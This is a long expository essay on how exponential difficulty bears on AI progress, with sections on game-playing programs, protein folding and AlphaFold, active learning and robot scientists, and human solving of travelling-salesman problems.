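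Theorists have proved that perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes exponential time in the worst case, at least for algorithms that don't use randomness. The proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. It applies to training and play together, so a program that played perfectly on every board would need exponential time for one or the other. This limit doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which plays on one board size and makes mistakes.

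KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, still makes some serious mistakes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent. Its most successful trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend because it didn't detect that the ring was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games. More search made KataGo harder to beat this way but did not remove the weakness. KataGo's training games had contained few such positions, so its estimates for them were unreliable.

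Chess has a similar problem with fortresses, positions in which a player with much less material can hold out forever behind a barrier. An evaluation function that gives weight to the extra pieces may score the position as winning for the stronger side. Searching deeper may not correct this, because the stronger side can keep shuffling its pieces and every line ends in a position with the same misleading score. The rule that ends such games in a draw applies only after each player has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a search would have to follow the shuffling for 100 moves to reach the draw. People can often recognise a fortress from its structure.

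Nobody has proved the result of perfect play from the start of either game, though most experts believe chess is a draw. Exact endgame tables cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, and each additional piece makes the tables roughly a hundred times larger. With a million times more storage and computing power, they could cover positions with up to ten pieces, but a game starts with 32.

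## Protein folding

Naam's examples of exponential difficulty include two from chemistry: protein folding and the exact modelling of molecules. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, separates two problems called "protein folding". One is to predict the final shape from the order of the amino acids, and the other is to explain how the chain reaches that shape so fast. Biologists can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins with little computation, but they didn't achieve this by solving the problems Naam had in mind.

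### Levinthal's paradox

In the 1960s the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal worked out how long a protein would need to find its shape by trial and error. In the usual illustration, a protein of 101 amino acids has 100 links, and each link can take three positions, which gives 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10^27 years, yet real proteins often fold within seconds.

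Searching through every possible shape of a protein would take far too long, even under very different assumptions. Karplus counts 10^70 shapes and estimates that the search would take 10^52 years. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, assume only two positions per amino acid and a trillion trials a second, and still get more than ten billion years.

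Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. He thought each one follows a special pathway, which might end in a shape that is easy to reach but not the most stable. But a protein unfolded in a test tube usually returns to the same shape, whatever state it starts from, which suggests that this shape is the most stable. This left the question of how a chain could find the most stable of 10^47 shapes without trying most of them.

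### A small bias toward the right shape

Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, answered with a very simple model. Each link is either right or wrong, there are two ways to be wrong, and links flip back and forth at random. A wrong link costs some extra energy U. The natural unit for U is kT, roughly the energy that random thermal motion gives to a small part of a molecule at temperature T. For a chain of N links, the average time until every link is right at once is about

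(1 + K)^N / (N·k₀), with K = 2·e^(−U/kT),

where k₀ is the rate at which a right link goes wrong.

K is the ratio of the time a link spends in wrong positions to the time it spends in the right one. If wrong positions have no energy penalty, K is 2, each link is right a third of the time, and the growth factor is Levinthal's 3. With a penalty of 2kT, K falls to 0.27 and each link is right 79 percent of the time. The chance that all 100 links are right at a given moment is then only about 4 in 100 billion, but the links flip so often that the chain reaches that state in about a second.

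The table applies the formula to two chain lengths, using Zwanzig and colleagues' chosen flipping rate of a billion corrections a second for each wrong link.

| Cost of a wrong link | Growth factor per link | Time for 100 links | Time for 200 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 10^29 years | 10^76 years |
| 1 kT | 1.74 | 400,000 years | 10^29 years |
| 2 kT | 1.27 | 1 second | 400 years |
| 3 kT | 1.10 | 1.5 microseconds | 9 milliseconds |

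The folding time in this model still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The bias lowers the growth factor b, and a modest reduction in b is enough to cut the folding time from 10^29 years to a second. With a bias of 2kT, doubling the available time allows about three more links, compared with 0.6 of a link without any bias. The chain resembles Simon's safe with the clicking dials, except that the bias toward each correct position is weak and a link can move out of its correct position again.

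This result arises partly because the model leaves out what makes folding difficult. In the model, each link is rewarded for being correct regardless of the other links. In a real protein, amino acids far apart on the chain end up touching, so whether a link helps depends on distant parts of the chain. According to Karplus, folding would not be NP-hard if each amino acid could find its position independently, or if only near neighbours affected one another.

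Two years later, Karplus and two colleagues ran a test that did include such contacts. They simulated chains of 27 beads on a cubic grid, with random attractions between the beads. A chain of this length has about 10^16 possible shapes. Of 200 random chains, at least 30 found their most stable shape, in about 5 × 10^7 steps each, so each sampled at most one in 200 million of its possible shapes. Most of the other chains did not fold reliably. The chains that folded were those whose most stable shape was clearly more stable than the others.

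### Funnels and folding times

These results led to the picture of a folding funnel. Each possible shape of the chain is a point in a landscape, and the height of the point is the shape's energy. Levinthal's landscape is a flat golf course with a single hole, while a funnel slopes toward the hole from most directions. *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels* (Dill and Chan, 1997) describes folding as a parallel flow, in which many copies of a chain start from different shapes and move downhill by different routes, with no need for a special pathway.

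Most random chains lack such a slope because one part of the chain can reach a low-energy position only by forcing another part into a high-energy one. Physicists call this frustration. In 1989 Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed that natural proteins have unusually little frustration, so that most of the attractions in the chain favour the same final shape.

Ivankov and Finkelstein object that a slope alone doesn't explain the experimental results. In a solution where the folded and unfolded states are equally stable, proteins still fold and unfold, and half-folded ones are almost never seen. So a barrier must separate the two states, and its height sets the folding time.

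In their theory the folded part grows like a crystal. Each amino acid that joins it loses its freedom to move but gains attractions to its new neighbours. The amino acids on the surface of the folded part have neighbours on only one side, so for them the gain doesn't yet cover the loss. The barrier is therefore proportional to the surface of the folded part and not to its volume. For a chain of L amino acids, the folding time is about

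10 nanoseconds × e^(c·L^(2/3)),

where c is between 0.5 for simple shapes and 1.5 for complicated ones. This cost is subexponential. The same power of 2/3 appears in the guarantee for the travelling salesman problem in three dimensions, again because a boundary grows more slowly than what it encloses.

For a chain of 100 amino acids, the formula gives folding times from half a millisecond to twelve days. Inside a cell, where the folded state is more stable, folding can be up to 100,000 times faster, so even the slowest of these chains could fold in seconds. But for much longer chains, the slowest folding times are impractically long. Ivankov and Finkelstein note that nobody has observed single compact units of more than about 500 amino acids, or large ones with very tangled shapes, and they think such units never had a chance to evolve. Longer proteins consist of several compact units, called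 domains, which fold almost independently, so these proteins are near-decomposable in Simon's sense.

### Why the model problems are NP-hard

Ngo and Marks (1991) proved in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* that finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain molecule is NP-hard, for energy formulas of the type that chemists use. Before 1990, many researchers had inferred from the number of possible shapes alone that no efficient program could predict a protein's shape. Ngo and Marks point out that this doesn't follow, since some problems with an enormous number of candidate solutions are easy.

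The proof encodes a number problem as a molecule. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. The list 1, 3 and 2 can be, since 1 + 2 = 3. The molecule has one straight stretch for each number, with a length proportional to that number, and each stretch can point in either of two directions. The ends of the chain must lie at fixed points, which the chain can reach without strain only if the stretches in the two directions have the same total length. A program that always found the lowest-energy shape would therefore also solve the number problem.

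The molecules in this proof are nothing like proteins. Ngo and Marks measure the size of a problem by the number of flexible joints rather than the length of the chain. The puzzle is easy when the numbers are small, because a solver can list every sum it can reach. It gets hard only when the numbers are huge, which makes the chain huge too. A puzzle with 100 numbers of 30 digits each would require a single molecule of about 10^32 atoms, weighing more than 2,000 tonnes.

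*On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, 1998) gives a later proof without this weakness. It models a protein as a chain of beads on a square grid, where each bead either avoids water or attracts it. The best shape has the most contacts between water-avoiding beads. Finding that shape is NP-complete (NP-hard, with answers that are quick to check), and the hard chains needn't be extremely long.

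Both proofs describe the worst case. Natural selection removes proteins that fold too slowly to be useful to a cell. Physics doesn't solve the hard cases, because a chain whose most stable shape was very hard to find would get stuck in another shape. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences*, a March 2026 article, considers whether the success of machine learning at predicting structures hints that P = NP. It concludes that real folding is more likely not an NP-complete problem, since natural chains visit only a tiny fraction of their possible shapes.

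Ngo and Marks concluded that, unless P = NP, an efficient program for predicting protein structures has to use properties of real proteins that their artificial molecules lack. They suggested compactness, since real proteins have very few gaps inside them. The most useful property turned out to be that proteins have evolutionary relatives.

### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose its 20th and 75th amino acids touch in the folded shape. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may no longer fit together unless another mutation makes the other smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and someone who compares thousands of related sequences can use this correlation to guess which amino acids touch. Each guess rules out a huge number of shapes.

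AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, combines these correlations with patterns from the about 170,000 proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured at the time. It refines its estimates of which parts of a protein lie close together, uses them to position the atoms, and repeats the process several times, each time starting from the previous result.

AlphaFold 2 was tested in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4, where 100 means a perfect match. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, compared with about 40 for the best teams in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) recalls the organisers' surprising announcement that DeepMind had "solved" the folding problem. In Karplus's terms,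 DeepMind had solved the prediction problem, because AlphaFold 2 doesn't show how a chain reaches its shape. In 1997 Karplus had expected prediction to come from analysing known structures rather than from simulating folding.

John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 2 takes 0.6 minutes on a single GPU to process a protein of 256 amino acids, and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500. The longer protein has about ten times as many amino acids and takes about 200 times as long, so the running time grows more slowly than the cube of the length. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

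In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold can identify the best of several proposed shapes quite accurately without any related sequences, but mostly can't find a good shape without them. The network therefore seems to have learned an evaluation function, as AlphaZero did, while the evolutionary record in related sequences replaces most of the search.

*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* describes an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that this success was essentially predictable. He argues that proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found ones that do, so their energy landscapes must be benign, and a program with enough data and computing power should be able to learn them. The claim that the landscapes are benign is sound, and the work on funnels supports it. But a benign landscape guarantees only that a program can follow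 the physics to the right shape, which may be very slow. In 2011 David Shaw's group did this for 12 small proteins on a purpose-built supercomputer, with no evolutionary data. Simulating one millisecond of folding took hundreds of billions of steps. The shortcut of learning from data took far less computation, but besides a benign landscape it needed enough related sequences and measured shapes to learn from.

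### Complexes, motion and proteins without relatives

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences. In 2022 researchers at Meta released ESMFold, which doesn't need a set of related sequences for each prediction because it uses a language model trained on millions of proteins. But ESMFold also does best on the kinds of sequence its language model has learned well, so it still depends on related sequences. Programs often predict the structures of computer-designed proteins well even though many of these proteins have no natural relatives, probably because designers choose unusually regular and stable shapes.

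Proteins usually work in groups called complexes, and predicting how several proteins fit together is harder than predicting the shape of one. At the 2024 CASP contest, the assessors considered the folding of single domains nearly solved because, for every domain, at least one team had predicted the overall shape correctly. They reported much less progress on complexes. Antibodies were especially difficult because the body makes new ones within weeks of an infection, so they share no long evolutionary history with their targets.

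Search became useful again for predicting antibody complexes. A team led by Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda got more than 60 percent of the antibody complexes right, mostly by trying a great many ways of fitting the two molecules together, while a typical team got about a quarter of the difficult complexes right. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024 to predict complexes of proteins with DNA, drugs and other molecules, also predicts antibody complexes more accurately when it runs up to 1,000 times and picks its best result.

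Many proteins change shape as they work. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two different folds. The programs found both folds for 35 percent of the proteins whose shapes were probably in the training data. Outside the training data, they succeeded with one protein out of seven, despite generating some 280,000 predictions. Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that some of the successes came from memorized shapes rather than learned physics. In 2025, Microsoft published BioEmu, a network that produces a range of shapes for a protein and estimates how often each occurs. It can generate thousands of shapes an hour on one GPU, whereas a conventional simulation might need months.

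### Naam's examples after AlphaFold

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's claim that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". Naam doesn't say which scenarios. If he meant the worst case of models like the one with water-avoiding beads, AlphaFold hasn't refuted him, since nobody has a polynomial-time method for those. He used folding as evidence that designing more intelligent minds might well be exponentially difficult too, and he didn't predict that structure prediction would fail.

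AlphaFold weakens that inference. Six years after Naam wrote, a program could predict the shapes of most natural proteins in minutes, although the model problems were as hard as ever. Biologists wanted the shapes of proteins that exist, and those are easy to predict for reasons that the models leave out. Knowing that some version of a task is exponentially hard is therefore little help in predicting how fast people or machines will get better at the version they care about.

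Naam's example of quantum systems has held up better. An exact calculation has to include every way of distributing a molecule's electrons among the available orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. Propane has 26 electrons and, even in the smallest standard set, 23 orbitals, so there are 1.3 trillion ways to distribute the electrons. A team at Fujitsu completed that calculation in 2024. For butane, which has only one more carbon atom and two more hydrogens, there are about 11,000 times as many ways.

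Approximations help less here than Naam's figure of n² suggests. The method chemists usually treat as their standard of accuracy, a form of coupled-cluster theory, takes time proportional to about n^7. A trillion times more computing power would let them handle molecules only about 52 times larger, so polynomial growth in computing time can limit them nearly as much as exponential growth. Faster methods exist, but they are less reliable. A large quantum computer could represent the electrons without listing every arrangement, but finding the lowest-energy state is believed to be hard in the worst case even for a quantum computer.

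Neural networks also provide shortcuts in chemistry. They learn to imitate density functional theory, an approximation that takes less computation than an exact solution, and can then give similar answers thousands of times faster. In 2025, researchers from Meta, Berkeley Lab and elsewhere published more than 100 million density functional theory calculations for training these networks. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours. The networks also copy the approximation's errors, so they speed up Naam's approximations without making the exact problem any easier.

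### What the shortcut cost

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, a small computation by the standards of 2020. Producing the training data took far more time and money. Max Perutz began working on haemoglobin in 1937 and took 22 years to determine its structure. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971 with seven structures and took half a century to reach the 170,000 that AlphaFold could learn from. The archive's managers estimate that measuring a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the training set would cost about $17 billion.

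That comes to $85 for each of the 200 million predictions. Measuring all those proteins in the laboratory would have cost $20 trillion. Most of the archive's cost isn't really a cost of AlphaFold, because biologists would have measured the archive's structures anyway for their own research. But computing power alone would not have been enough to build AlphaFold in 1971, because it also required the measured structures and billions of protein sequences, most of which laboratories collected after 2000.

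No archive of comparable size exists for protein motion. Microsoft trained BioEmu on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion, along with static structures and measurements of protein stability. Simulating 200 milliseconds takes about 10^14 steps at the usual step length.

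## Scientific experiments and other well-chosen questions

AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had measured for their own purposes. A solver that can choose what to measure may need far fewer measurements, because one good experiment can rule out a large share of the possible answers.

### Halving the possibilities

Suppose one of 1,048,576 hypotheses is true, and a solver can ask yes/no questions that split the remaining ones evenly. After one answer 524,288 remain, after two 262,144, and after twenty only one. In general, N hypotheses take log2(N) questions. If the hypotheses are the 2^n settings of n switches, n questions are enough. A solver that can ask twice as many questions can handle twice as many switches, whereas doubling the number of settings a brute-force search can try lets it handle only one more switch.

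Such questions don't always exist. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives the example of a secret string of n bits, like a password, when the only possible question is whether a particular guess is right. Each "no" removes one candidate, so the solver may need 2^n − 1 guesses in whatever order it makes them. A four-digit PIN can take 9,999 guesses. Someone who could ask whether the PIN is below 5,000, and so on, would need at most 14 questions. The list of hypotheses is the same in both cases, so the difficulty comes from the questions that the lock will answer. (A clicking safe like Simon's answers a separate question about each dial.)

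Suppose that exactly two of 1,000 blood samples are infected. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so 19 tests would find the right one if each test ruled out about half of the remaining pairs. But a laboratory that tests one sample at a time needs about 667 tests on average. Dasgupta proves in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that for problems of this kind, no order of testing gets the average below an eighth of the samples. If the laboratory can test a mixture of drops from many samples, it can split the pairs much more evenly, and about 20 tests are enough.

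### Thresholds and narrow windows

Suppose a drug kills a bacterium above some unknown dose, and a laboratory wants to find that dose to within a fraction ε of the range it is testing. It needs about 1/ε tests if it picks doses at random, but only log2(1/ε) if it always tests the middle of the range that could still contain the threshold.

| Error allowed (ε) | Random doses | Chosen doses |
|---|---|---|
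| 1 percent | about 100 | 7 |
| 0.1 percent | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 percent | about 1,000,000 | 20 |

Doubling the number of tests halves the error if the tests are random, but squares it if they are chosen, for example reducing it from one part in a thousand to one in a million.

This advantage can disappear after a small change to the problem. Suppose the drug works only within a window of doses, and a failed test doesn't show whether the dose was too low or too high. If the window covers a quarter of the range, about four random tests will hit it, and about 20 more will locate both edges to within 0.1 percent. If it covers only 0.1 percent of the range, finding it can take about 1,000 tests, and choosing the doses cleverly doesn't help, just as cleverness doesn't help in guessing a random password.

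Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* generalizes this. Among all pairs of remaining hypotheses that differ enough to matter, let ρ be the share that will lose at least one member after a good question, whatever the answer. Any strategy needs at least about 1/ρ questions, and some strategy needs only about d/ρ, where d measures how varied the hypotheses are. ρ is 1/2 for the threshold and about ε for the narrowest windows. A new kind of test can raise ρ. For example, if a blood marker showed whether a failed dose was too low or too high, the laboratory could go back to halving.

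### Learning a hidden machine

A sealed box has two buttons, a and b, and a lamp. It contains an automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each press moves the automaton to another state, and the state determines whether the lamp is on. The task is to draw a diagram of the states without opening the box.

Learning from existing records is hard. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, recall that Gold and Angluin proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of observations is NP-hard. One later proof starts from the problem of seating guests at a limited number of tables so that no two who quarrel share a table. The observations are chosen so that guests who quarrel must lead to different states. A small enough automaton that fits them therefore gives a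 seating plan, with each state as a table. Dumitru and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even when the data are a complete record of one run of the machine.

Accepting a larger automaton doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case. According to *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993), no polynomial-time method can guarantee an automaton smaller than the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the smallest possible size, unless P = NP.

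Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a solver can learn the machine in polynomial time if it can ask two kinds of question. It can reset the box, press any sequence of buttons and look at the lamp. It can also propose a complete diagram to a teacher, who either accepts it or supplies a sequence on which it fails. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* works through a box whose lamp is on when someone has pressed b 3, 7, 11 or 15 times, and so on:

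1. The solver sees no light at first and proposes a machine with one state and a lamp that never lights. The teacher answers with the sequence bbb.
2. The solver searches along this sequence for the point where its diagram goes wrong. It finds that pressing bb lights the lamp after one b but not at the start, so these must be two different states.
3. Its new diagram still has no lit state, and the teacher gives bbb again. The solver finds a third state, after bb, from which one more b lights the lamp.
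4. Pressing b in that state leads to a lit lamp, which matches none of the three known states. The solver adds a fourth, and its next diagram is correct.

For a machine with m states and k buttons, the method needs at most m proposals and about m²(1 + k) button sequences, plus a few more sequences to analyse each failed proposal. Identifying a machine with 100 states and two buttons takes about 31,000 sequences if no counterexample is longer than 1,000 presses, even though there are more than 10^250 such machines. Since the number of questions grows roughly as m², doubling it lets the solver handle about 1.41 times as many states.

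Neither kind of question is enough alone. If the lamp lights only after one secret sequence, finding it by pressing buttons is like guessing a password. Angluin (1990) proves in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that proposals alone also fail, because an unhelpful teacher can always pick a counterexample that eliminates very few of the possible machines.

Scientists have no teacher to check their diagrams and return counterexamples, but Angluin shows that random tests can take the teacher's place. A diagram that passes enough of them is probably right about most sequences, though it may be wrong about a rare one such as the secret code. Existing records can also be enough if they happen to include the sequences that distinguish the states. The advantage of asking questions is that the solver can obtain exactly those sequences.

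### Finding causes by experiment

If people who take vitamins are healthier, vitamins may improve health, or healthy people may be more likely to take vitamins. An experimenter who assigns the vitamins by coin toss removes every other influence on who takes them. If health still varies with vitamin use, vitamins affect health. If it doesn't, either health affects vitamin use or the two have no direct link. Observing people without intervening can show which.

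Eight variables have about 784 billion possible patterns of causes, even without feedback loops. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that four experiments can identify the right one. The experimenter numbers the variables from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and the third every variable whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes exactly one of them. In the fourth experiment, the experimenter only observes.

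To find which of N variables affect which others, log2(N) + 1 experiments are enough. For 1,024 variables that is 11 experiments, while an experimenter who randomizes one variable at a time may need 1,023. If the equipment can randomize at most 16 variables at once, 191 experiments are enough. Each experiment gives information about many pairs of variables, so it can eliminate far more than half of the possibilities.

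Eberhardt and colleagues assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and no feedback, and that each experiment yields enough data to show exactly which variables depend on which. Real gene networks have feedback. The last assumption also leaves out much of the work, since an experiment that randomizes 512 variables at once may need an enormous number of samples.

### Robot scientists

Ross King's group tested automatic experiment selection on real yeast. Each strain lacked one gene that yeast needs to make certain amino acids, and it grew only if its food included a chemical that made up for the loss. The task was to find which step of this process each missing gene controlled. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight strains and nine chemicals. Adding the chemicals singly or in pairs gives 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken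 the group's robot more than 180 days, but it was limited to five rounds, or ten days.

After each round, the software dropped the hypotheses that had predicted the wrong result. It then picked the experiment that minimized the expected cost of identifying the gene's function. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

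The hundredfold saving over random choice is a poor measure of how well the software chose. The chemicals' relative prices ranged from 10 to 9,375, and the most expensive one accounts for almost 90 percent of the average price of a random experiment, so avoiding it would have saved most of the money. The threefold saving over the cheapest-first rule is a better measure. People did about as well as the software, which the paper describes as "competitive with human performance".

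For five of the eight genes, several functions remained possible at the end because the laboratory didn't have the chemicals needed to tell them apart. No choice among the available experiments could have settled which was correct.

The group's next robot, Adam, started work at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam looked for the genes behind enzymes that yeast was known to have. It shortlisted genes by comparing yeast genes with known genes from other organisms, then grew yeast strains that lacked the shortlisted genes. By 2009 Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence. King's group confirmed by hand three genes for one enzyme, whose genes had been a puzzle for 50 years, but described the new knowledge as modest.

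Adam's model of yeast included about 1,200 genes, so there were nearly 16,000 ways to pair a gene with one of the 13 enzymes. Existing knowledge had cut these to 20 before Adam grew any yeast. That reduction equals almost ten halvings, which is more than the experiments contributed.

Later automated laboratories mostly look for a good recipe instead of a true hypothesis. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 review, describes a system that optimized a test of enzyme activity after trying 7 percent of the possible combinations of settings. If each variable has ten settings, this 14-fold reduction lets a laboratory include about one more variable. A Japanese system for growing retinal cells tried 143 of some 200 million possible combinations in 111 days. It found one that worked much better than the starting recipe, though nobody knows how close it is to the best.

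In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported results from a laboratory in which the AI model GPT-5 designed the experiments to make a protein cheaply outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in six rounds, and the cost per gram fell 40 percent below the previous best. The result doesn't show how much of this reduction came from the quality of the model's choices and how much from the large number of mixtures it could try.

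### Waiting for answers

Twenty halving experiments of two days each take 40 days, because the experimenter needs each result to choose the next dose. Large reductions in this time require far more equipment. A laboratory that tests three doses at once can cut the range into four parts each round, so it needs ten rounds. With 31 doses at once it needs four rounds, and with 1,023 it needs two. Halving the number of rounds requires squaring the number of parts, so the argument from exponential cost applies to equipment. It doesn't apply to the causal experiments, since the experimenter can plan all 11 in advance and run them at the same time.

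Faster thinking helps even less when the experiment is slow. Some of Adam's experiments lasted five days. If a machine planned the next one in a second and a person took an hour, the machine would finish less than 1 percent sooner. It would gain more by finding a better experiment or by predicting the result well enough to skip the experiment.

A solver needs more questions when some answers are wrong. If each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, it needs at least 38 questions on average to learn what 20 reliable ones would tell it. At 25 percent it needs about 106, and at 40 percent about 690. For a given error rate, the number of questions rises by the same factor for a thousand hypotheses as for a trillion, so it still grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. This assumes that repeating a question gives a fresh chance of a correct answer, but a contaminated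 chemical gives the same wrong result every time. The most informative tests are also often the least reliable. For example, at a dose near the threshold, some bacteria die and others survive.

### Choosing the next question

A solver also has to find a question that splits the hypotheses, which can take more computation than running the experiment. Angluin describes a strategy that predicts each result by a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so a solver that starts with N hypotheses makes at most log2(N) mistakes. But a solver with 2^100 hypotheses can't list them all to count the votes.

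Sometimes a solver can follow the majority vote without storing every possible answer. Suppose it must find the list of rules in a puzzle with 100 switches, where each rule mentions at most three switches. There are about 1.3 million possible rules and 2^1,300,000 possible lists. The solver starts by assuming that every rule applies. Each time it sees a permitted setting, it deletes the rules that the setting breaks. Angluin shows that this is equivalent to the majority vote, although the solver never stores more than 1.3 million rules.

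Without such a shortcut, a common approach is to ask whichever question splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Dasgupta proves that when all N hypotheses are equally likely, this takes at most 4·ln(N) times as many questions on average as the best possible strategy. The guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 55 for a million hypotheses. Finding the most even split may also require an approximation. Computing a strategy with a substantially better guarantee is NP-hard in general.

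For some problems, no polynomial-time method can make good use of the answers. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows this for hidden logical formulas and several kinds of automaton, assuming that breaking RSA or solving one of two related problems is hard. A solver may then have enough answers to identify the formula but be unable to work out what it is in polynomial time.

### A model of rising costs per discovery

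Many AI research systems generate candidates, such as proofs or molecules, without choosing questions to investigate. They keep the candidates that pass a check and train on them. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models this process and shows that each new discovery takes more attempts than the last, because the system keeps finding things it already has.

If the probability of generating the j-th most likely discovery is proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1, the expected search cost of D different discoveries grows as D^α, and the average cost per discovery grows as D^(α−1). When α is 2, the system generates the most likely discovery 10,000 times as often as the hundredth. Finding ten times as many discoveries then multiplies the search cost by 100, so returns diminish, but far more slowly than if the cost grew exponentially.

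The exponent α is an input to the model, so the model can't predict how steeply costs will rise in any particular science. The model also assumes that a constant share of candidates is valid and that the check accepts a constant share of the valid ones. Avestimehr and colleagues call the cost law "not universal" and leave out new ways of measuring, new concepts and causal experiments. Using one of these can change which discoveries are easy, which would change the ranking or α in the model. Similarly, if expert guidance raises the share of candidates that are new and valid from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the system makes about ten times as many discoveries with the same computation.

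Errors in checking become more serious as discoveries get rarer. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid and the check wrongly accepts 1 percent of those. If one candidate in 100 is a new discovery, the system accepts one false result for every two real ones. If only one in 10,000 is, it accepts 50 false results for each real one, and then trains on them. Laboratory tests of new molecules have this problem, while programs that verify formal proofs avoid it almost entirely.

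## People solving hard search problems

The argument for diminishing returns compares the best solver with the next best, so it depends on how large a problem people can already solve. Without tools, people find exact answers only to very small problems. They do much better when a good answer is enough and the problem is shown as a picture.

### Drawing a short tour by eye

MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, asked people to draw the shortest round trip through 10 or 20 dots. They analysed tours from 45 people for the 10-dot problems and 20 people for the 20-dot problems. People's tours are typically no more than 1 percent longer than the shortest possible, according to a review by MacGregor and Chu (2011), *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman and Related Problems*, quoted by Zaborski (2020) in *Visual and cognitive aspects of transport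 problems*. That may overstate typical performance, since the 0.75 percent reported for the 1996 experiments describes the best performances. In a later study, adults found the shortest tour for 42 percent of problems with 5, 10 or 15 dots, and seven-year-olds for 20 percent.

Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, tested 40 people on larger problems, with 10 to 120 dots on a screen and no time limit. Above 70 dots, their tours were about 11 percent longer than the best known ones. The average time was roughly 6 seconds plus 1.7 seconds per dot, or three and a half minutes for 120 dots. Part of that time was spent moving the mouse. Five other people traced finished tours as fast as they could, and subtracting their times suggests deciding took about 1.1 seconds per dot. A repeat with 70 new people gave very similar times.

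These people stopped when they liked and could not know whether a shorter tour existed, so they were not solving the travelling salesman problem in linear time. But the quality of their tours hardly changed between 70 and 120 dots. For tours of that quality, a person with twice the time could handle about twice as many dots, so exponential growth in search time did not limit them. At 1.7 seconds per dot, a person would take 39 hours to draw a tour of the 81,998 South Korean bars, compared with about an hour for Helsgaun's program.

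Psychologists disagree about how people do this. MacGregor and Ormerod noticed that people tend to visit the outermost dots in order, as if following a rubber band stretched around the set, and fit in the interior dots on the way. The shortest tour does the same. Problems with more interior dots were harder, in that people's tours differed more, while the total number of dots mattered less. Iris van Rooij and two colleagues replied in 2003 that people may simply avoid crossing their own path. Any tour that never crosses itself visits the outermost dots in order, so both strategies would produce similar tours.

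*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) proposes another explanation, in which people see clusters of dots, find a path through each cluster and join the paths. Participants marked the clusters they saw and also drew tours of the same dots. In 52 percent of trials, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly. This strategy would greatly reduce the search, because twenty dots have about 6 × 10^16 tours, but if they form four clusters of five, each cluster has only 120 orders and there are three ways round the clusters. It may miss the shortest tour, though, since that tour may leave a cluster before visiting all its dots.

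### When the distances don't match the picture

A map shows all the distances between cities at once, while a table lists each one separately, which takes 45 numbers for 10 cities and 7,140 for 120. In 1974 the psychologist Polivanova asked people to find the shortest tour of 4 to 10 cities, shown either as dots or as a table of distances. People were faster and found the shortest tour more often with dots, according to the review's summary, which Zaborski quotes. The advantage was smaller for four or five cities, where there are at most 12 tours to compare.

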